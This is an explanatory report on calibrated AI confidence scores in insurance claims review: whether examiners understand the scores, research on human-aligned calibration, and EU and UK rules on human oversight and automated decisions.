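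If both kinds of error are equally bad, the best policy is to pay when the AI's probability and the examiner's confidence disagree, and refuse when both are high or both are low. That would get 300 of the 400 claims right. A sensible examiner would never discover this policy, because they become more willing to pay when either the probability or their own confidence rises. The best policy that follows this pattern gets 280 right. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez prove that there are infinitely many situations like this, in which a reasonable person using a calibrated score won't make the best decisions.

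Their remedy is human alignment. A score is aligned if the true chance of cover never falls when the AI's probability and the examiner's confidence both rise or stay the same. The maximum alignment error is the largest violation of this rule, which in the table is the drop of 40 percentage points from 80% to 40% along the bottom row. With no violations, some reasonable policy is also the best one, and the smaller the violations, the smaller the loss.

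One way to achieve alignment is to calibrate the score separately for each level of the examiner's own confidence. The screen would then show 10%, 70%, 80% or 40%, depending on the group, and an examiner who pays whenever the number is above 50% would get all 300 right. Unlike an inflated score, each number is the actual success rate for a narrower group of claims.

The system has to record the examiner's opinion before it shows a score, so this method suits a process in which examiners decide first. The insurer also needs enough past decisions in each group to measure the rates. Because the adjusted number already includes the examiner's opinion, an examiner who weighs it against that opinion again counts the same evidence twice. If the insurer trusts the adjusted number enough to rely on it alone, software could apply the 50% rule once the examiner has entered an opinion.

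#### Testing it with cards

Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2025), in *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making*, tested the idea by having 703 people play a card game. In each of 24 rounds, players saw 21 cards from a pile of 65 and guessed whether a card drawn at random would be red or black. They then saw an AI's calibrated probability of red and could change their guess. The researchers varied the alignment by choosing which cards players saw, without changing how well the AI was calibrated.

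Players whose first guess was not the best one were at least 15 percentage points more likely to end with the best guess in the two better-aligned groups than in the worst-aligned group. This is a large effect, but the experiment produced it by changing the players' own information, which an insurer can't do for its examiners.

The insurer could adjust the AI's numbers, as the researchers did for a fourth group. This cut the maximum alignment error from 0.20 to 0.12, but improved players' chance of ending with the best guess by only about 2 percentage points. The evidence for that gain was strong when a player's first guess was right and weak when it was wrong. The researchers suggest that finer adjustments based on more data might help more.

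#### Learning when to trust the AI

Corvelo Benz, Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez (2026), in *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment*, extend the theory to people who improve with experience. They measure learning by regret, the total loss from not having followed the best policy from the start. Let *H* be the number of levels of the person's own confidence, *B* the number of different AI scores and *T* the number of decisions. In the worst case, any learner's regret grows at least in proportion to

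$$\sqrt{H \times B \times T}$$

With perfect alignment, their algorithm keeps regret to the order of

$$\sqrt{H \times T \log T}$$

so the number of different AI scores no longer matters. An examiner with four levels of confidence and an AI with ten possible scores would otherwise have 40 combinations to learn about. With alignment, there are only four cut-offs to learn, one for each level of the examiner's confidence.

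The researchers ran their algorithm on data from the card game and from an earlier study of advice on paintings, cities, sarcasm and income. Although none of the scores was perfectly aligned, the algorithm learned faster on every task except income than a method that treated every combination separately. They recruited no new participants, so this shows how quickly an algorithm can learn, not how quickly people do. The theory also assumes that the learner always finds out the right answer, but an examiner who refuses a claim may never learn whether the refusal was correct.

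### When to change the display first

If a test shows that examiners misread the score and that this affects what they do, a better display is worth trying before a new threshold. Moving the threshold changes which claims they see, but they will still misread the scores. If they read the score correctly but miss errors because they are rushed or can't get the evidence, there is no misreading for a new display to correct.

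The insurer should judge a display by both the catch rate and the false-overturn rate. Its review queue has 115 wrong and 185 correct decisions, and an error costs as much as 50 reviews. Each extra percentage point on the catch rate therefore saves the equivalent of about 58 reviews, while each extra point on the false-overturn rate costs about 93. In the experiment with law school test questions, people who saw probabilities corrected 7.5 points more of the AI's errors but also rejected 7.5 points more of its correct answers. If the insurer counted only the errors caught, the same change would look like a success, but it would cost the equivalent of about 260 reviews more than it saved.

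Display also matters more when staff know things the system can't observe, such as what an adjuster saw at the house. Nalisnick and colleagues show that a rule for delegating cases must be calibrated finely enough to identify where the person is better than the AI. This gets harder as the person's expertise grows, and becomes impossible when that expertise depends on information hidden from the system. No threshold on the AI's score can then pick out the right claims for review, so it may be better to give the adjuster a score they can easily combine with what they know.

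A clearer letter to policyholders is the only remedy that can help correct decisions nobody reviews. If it raised the share of wrong decisions that policyholders catch from 10% to 50%, about 15 more of the 37 errors that go out would be corrected. That would be worth about 740 reviews, before subtracting the cost of handling the complaints. None of these experiments shows that a letter could achieve this, but the insurer could test it by sending two versions and auditing a sample of each.

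A new display makes the old measurements out of date, so the insurer should settle on the display first, let examiners get used to it, and then measure the rates it uses to calculate the threshold.

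## What laws and organisations require of reviewers' understanding

An insurer may have legal as well as financial reasons to check that its examiners understand the scores they see. The main European rules on human review of AI are Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), and the articles that have replaced Article 22 in the UK. None of them sets a confidence level below which a person must review a decision or requires a test of whether reviewers understand what they are shown.

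### The EU AI Act

Article 14 covers AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk. The provider, meaning the company that supplies the system, must design it so that people can oversee it effectively. In the current wording, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the provider must ensure that overseers are "enabled, as appropriate and proportionate" to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for faults
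- stay aware that they may rely on its output too much, which the Act calls automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt the system.

Article 14 says overseers must be "enabled" to interpret the system's output correctly, so a provider has to make this possible, but the article doesn't require anyone to show that overseers do it. Staying aware of automation bias is also easier than resisting it. In the experiment with photographs of cities, most people who were told that the AI was overconfident recognised the problem, but their final answers did not improve significantly.

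*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) explains that oversight is partly meant to reduce the risks that remain after a provider has met the Act's other requirements, such as those on data, record keeping, transparency and accuracy. If an overseer misses an error because they misread the score, there may therefore be nobody else to catch it.

Article 14 sets only one numerical requirement for human review. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match from a remote biometric identification system, such as one that recognises faces, before anyone acts on it. EU or national lawmakers can waive this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum where they consider it disproportionate.

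If each of two checkers rejects 60% of wrong matches and their mistakes are independent, both will confirm only 16% of wrong matches, compared with 40% for one checker. But if both take a match score of 95 to mean near-certainty, they will tend to make the same mistakes, and the second check will add much less. Requiring two checkers therefore doesn't remove the need to find out how they interpret the score.

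These duties don't apply yet. The regulation that delayed them came into force on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley's summary, *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into products. One reason for the delay was to give companies time to get the standards and guidelines that turn the requirements into working procedures. Those standards could still specify how to check whether people interpret an output correctly.

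The same regulation weakened Article 4's more general duty on "AI literacy", the skills and knowledge people need to use AI responsibly. Employers previously had to ensure that their staff had sufficient AI literacy. Under the amended text, they must take measures to support its development but need not "guarantee any specific level of AI literacy of any individual" (quoted in *AI literacy*, a guide by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur). An employer could therefore comply by providing suitable training, even if one examiner still read the confidence scale backwards.

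### Scores that others rely on

Article 22 of the GDPR, which already applies, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. An insurer that relies on the contract or consent exception must at least let the policyholder give their view, contest the decision and have a human intervene.

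The Court of Justice of the European Union applied this article to a probability in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA case. SCHUFA is a German company that estimates how likely people are to repay their debts, based on how others with similar characteristics have behaved. After a lender refused a woman a loan, she asked SCHUFA for the information it held about her. SCHUFA gave her the score and outlined its method, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It argued that its business partners made the actual decisions.

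The Court ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it to decide whether to offer a contract. The German court had found that a low score led banks to refuse a consumer loan almost every time. The Court was also concerned that if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain the score and the bank would not know enough to explain it.

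The Court didn't specify how often a lender must follow a score to count as drawing "strongly" on it, or consider whether bank staff understood the score. It did say that national laws allowing such decisions must require appropriate statistical procedures and measures to minimise errors. That could support a demand for calibration, but it concerns how a company produces a score, not how people interpret it.

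The ruling's implications are less clear for a claims examiner who approves nearly all of the AI's refusals. Arguably, the AI is then making the decision and the examiner's approval is a formality. But SCHUFA and the bank were separate companies, which separated the score from the explanation of it. An insurer that runs its own system doesn't have that problem. The examiner may also agree so often because the AI is usually right, so a court would need to know more than how often the examiner agreed.

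Companies that break Article 22 can face large fines. *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, published by the European Data Protection Board in October 2026, describes a case that began with complaints from 171 French drivers. The Dutch regulator found that between 2018 and 2022 Uber had automatically deactivated drivers' accounts over suspected fraud or low customer ratings, costing them income, and had not told them enough about how it made these decisions. Uber has stopped the practice and appealed against the fine.

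The European Commission had also proposed changing Article 22. In March 2026, the digital rights group EDRi reported in *Assessment of the first draft* that a compromise text member states were discussing appeared to drop that change.

### Meaningful human involvement in the UK

The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced the UK's version of Article 22, and the new rules took effect on 5 February 2026 (Leiu, 2026, *Automated decision-making*). A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Companies can generally make significant decisions this way, but they face tighter limits when using sensitive data such as health records. They must tell people about these decisions and let them respond, contest the decision and get a human to intervene.

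The law firm Hogan Lovells stresses the difference between human involvement in a decision and human intervention after it. If an examiner reads a claim before the insurer makes its decision, that is involvement. An examiner who first sees the claim after the policyholder complains is intervening, and the original decision was still solely automated.

The Act doesn't define "meaningful", but the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, proposed criteria in draft guidance, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026). Reviewers should have the authority to change a decision, consider the data behind it, and be "suitably trained and qualified to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations, and risks". These criteria apply to every decision, and the organisation should record how a person was involved.

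If the household insurer were British, its refusals would probably count as significant decisions, since the ICO mentions denial of insurance as an effect to consider. With a threshold of 90%, the 700 claims in its sample that skip review would be solely automated. Auditing some of them wouldn't change this for the rest, because the ICO doesn't accept occasional spot checks as meaningful involvement in decisions that nobody checked. The manager's choice of threshold wouldn't change it either, because the ICO doesn't count designing a system as involvement in a particular decision.

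The 300 escalated claims would fall outside the rules on automated decisions only if the examiners' reviews were meaningful. A policyholder's rights therefore depend partly on whether the examiner understands the score, although the ICO hasn't set a minimum level of understanding.

The ICO's 2019 advice came closer to describing what reviewers need to know. According to Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision-making* (2019), the ICO suggested showing reviewers a confidence score with each output. It also recommended training them to be sceptical and giving them a sense of how often the system could be wrong. It did not recommend a comprehension test, which could check whether reviewers had that sense.

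Police decisions are subject to a similar test of meaningful involvement. A decision by the intelligence services, however, counts as entirely automated under the Act only if the process gives nobody "an opportunity" to accept, reject or influence it. A decision might therefore fall outside that definition even if an officer who could have intervened never looked at the score.

The ICO's guidance was still a draft in August 2026, according to Arnold & Porter's *The ICO's New Statutory Duty to Produce an AI Code of Practice* (2026). The ICO must also write a statutory code on AI and automated decisions. Courts will have to take the code into account where relevant, which gives it more weight than ordinary guidance.

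### What happens in practice

The ICO found that employers can be wrong about how meaningful their reviews are. It looked at how more than 30 employers used automated recruitment tools, many of which give each applicant a "fit" score. Most believed that their hiring managers made the decisions, but the ICO concludes in *Meaningful human involvement* that the employers were often using the tools to make solely automated decisions.

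In one of its case studies, a tool marks candidates red, amber or green. The hiring manager has been trained to review every score. In practice, the manager reviews the green candidates properly but only glances at the red ones before rejecting them, which amounts to rubber-stamping those rejections. Better knowledge of the scale might not have helped, because the manager already knew to review every score but lacked either the time or the inclination.

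#### The insurer in Microsoft's account

Filcik describes a real insurer that cut its review work by nearly half after calibrating confidence scores on representative documents. It worked with Microsoft engineers on a system that classified pages, extracted values and linked each value to its place in the document. The insurer then used the scores and links, instead of one universal threshold, to choose which values people should check.

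The insurer could also add new types of form 75% faster than with its previous systems, and the new system classified more than 97% of pages correctly. These figures come from the company that sells the product. They cover the whole system, so some of the reduction in review work may have come from better classification or extraction rather than calibration.

None of those figures measures whether the reviewers understood the scores. The reviewers may not have needed to understand them precisely if software chose the cases and linked to the relevant line of the document. A reviewer can check the extracted number against the one on the page without knowing what 0.80 means. Interpreting an exclusion in an insurance policy requires more judgement, and a misread score could have more influence there.

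#### A threshold in a public service

Allegheny County's child-welfare hotline required a second opinion from a supervisor when the risk score reached 18 out of 20, but only for decisions not to investigate. The rule therefore guarded against missing a child in danger, but not against investigating a family unnecessarily.

De-Arteaga and colleagues could use the county's records to study how workers responded to wrong scores, but not to learn what a worker thought an 18 meant. For that, the county would have had to ask its staff. A score on a scale from 1 to 20 need not correspond to a percentage, but someone could easily read 18 out of 20 as a 90% chance that a child would be removed from home.

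#### What an override rate leaves out

The override rate, or how often reviewers change the AI's answer, is much easier to collect. *Data Subject Rights*, guidance from the Abu Dhabi Global Market (ADGM) financial centre, recommends monitoring how often reviewers accept or reject an AI's output. A sudden change in the override rate is a useful warning sign, but the rate is little evidence of whether the reviewers are right.

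In the earlier example, the insurer's examiners changed 106 of 300 escalated decisions, an override rate of 35%. They corrected 69 wrong decisions but made 37 correct ones wrong, leaving 83 wrong. Another team could also change 106 decisions but correct 100 and make only 6 wrong, which would leave 21 wrong. The two teams would look identical on a dashboard that showed only overrides.

| What the insurer measures | What it learns | What it still doesn't know |
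|---|---|---|
| AI's accuracy at each score | How reliable the scores are | Whether examiners know this |
| Number of cases below the threshold | How much work to expect | How many errors examiners will catch |
| Override rate | How often examiners disagree with the AI | Whether they are right to disagree |
| Attendance at training | Who was there | What they learned |
| Comprehension test results | What examiners think a score means | Whether they use it well under pressure |

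Organisations can often get the first four measurements from systems they already have, but the last requires a separate exercise. This may be partly why they seldom have evidence of comprehension to show a regulator.

### Should comprehension tests be mandatory?

The case for a mandatory test depends on how much the law already expects of reviewers. In the UK, a company that has meaningful human involvement doesn't have to provide the safeguards for automated decisions. If its reviewers don't understand the output, the customer may lose those safeguards without getting a competent review. The ICO's findings on recruitment suggest that companies can't always judge whether their reviewers understand the output. Reviewers can't always judge this either, because in the experiments on uncertainty, people's confidence in their own understanding was a poor guide to how well they understood.

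A test that asks people to explain what a screen means would also give "correctly interpret" in Article 14 a practical definition. Hospital staff in the nurse-scheduling study misread the uncertainty bands even after opening the explanation, so a provider could not show that a screen enables correct interpretation just by pointing to a help button.

Cost is a serious objection, particularly for small organisations. The EU's recent changes followed consultations in which, according to the European Commission, businesses and others reported difficulties that could jeopardise key parts of the AI Act. In the UK, the ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) includes the cost to each organisation of becoming familiar with new guidance, which comes before any cost of testing people.

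For a larger insurer, the test itself need not cost much. If ten examiners each spend four hours on it and their time costs $60 an hour, the total is $2,400. In the earlier example, each extra percentage point on the catch rate saved the equivalent of about 58 reviews per thousand claims, or roughly $1,150. If the test led examiners to raise their catch rate by just over two points, the insurer would recover the $2,400 within a thousand claims. These figures exclude the work of designing the test and establishing the right answers to old claims. A firm with two examiners would have to do much of the same preparation, and its results would be too imprecise to reveal anything but a gross misunderstanding.

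The other objection is that a compulsory test would become a formality. Provimedia's *AI Literacy under Article 4 of the EU AI Act* already advertises an AI literacy certificate that takes about 90 minutes and costs from €9.90 per employee, although the same page states that the law doesn't require one. A general course may be worthwhile, but it can't show whether an examiner understands what the 60% on a particular claims screen means.

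Even a well-designed test could give false reassurance. The hiring manager in the ICO's case study could have passed one and still rejected the red candidates at a glance. In the fact-checking experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, correcting how people weighed the AI's estimate would have improved accuracy by only about 0.1 points. Certifying overseers could also lead more people to overrate human oversight. Johannes Walter, a researcher at the German economic institute ZEW, warns in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* that too many people already see it as a "panacea".

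These objections are stronger against licensing individual reviewers than against testing the display. A provider could test its display on a sample of typical users before selling it and publish how many interpreted the score correctly. One test would then serve many customers, and nobody would have to guarantee that every employee understands the score, a guarantee the amended Article 4 also avoids requiring. The organisation using the system would still need to measure how many errors its own reviewers catch, since a provider can't test for an hourly quota or an incomplete claim file.

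The UK could introduce a requirement like this without another Act of Parliament. With Parliament's approval, the Secretary of State can make regulations under Article 22D about which cases count as meaningful human involvement. Those regulations could exclude reviews by people who have never shown that they understand the system's output.
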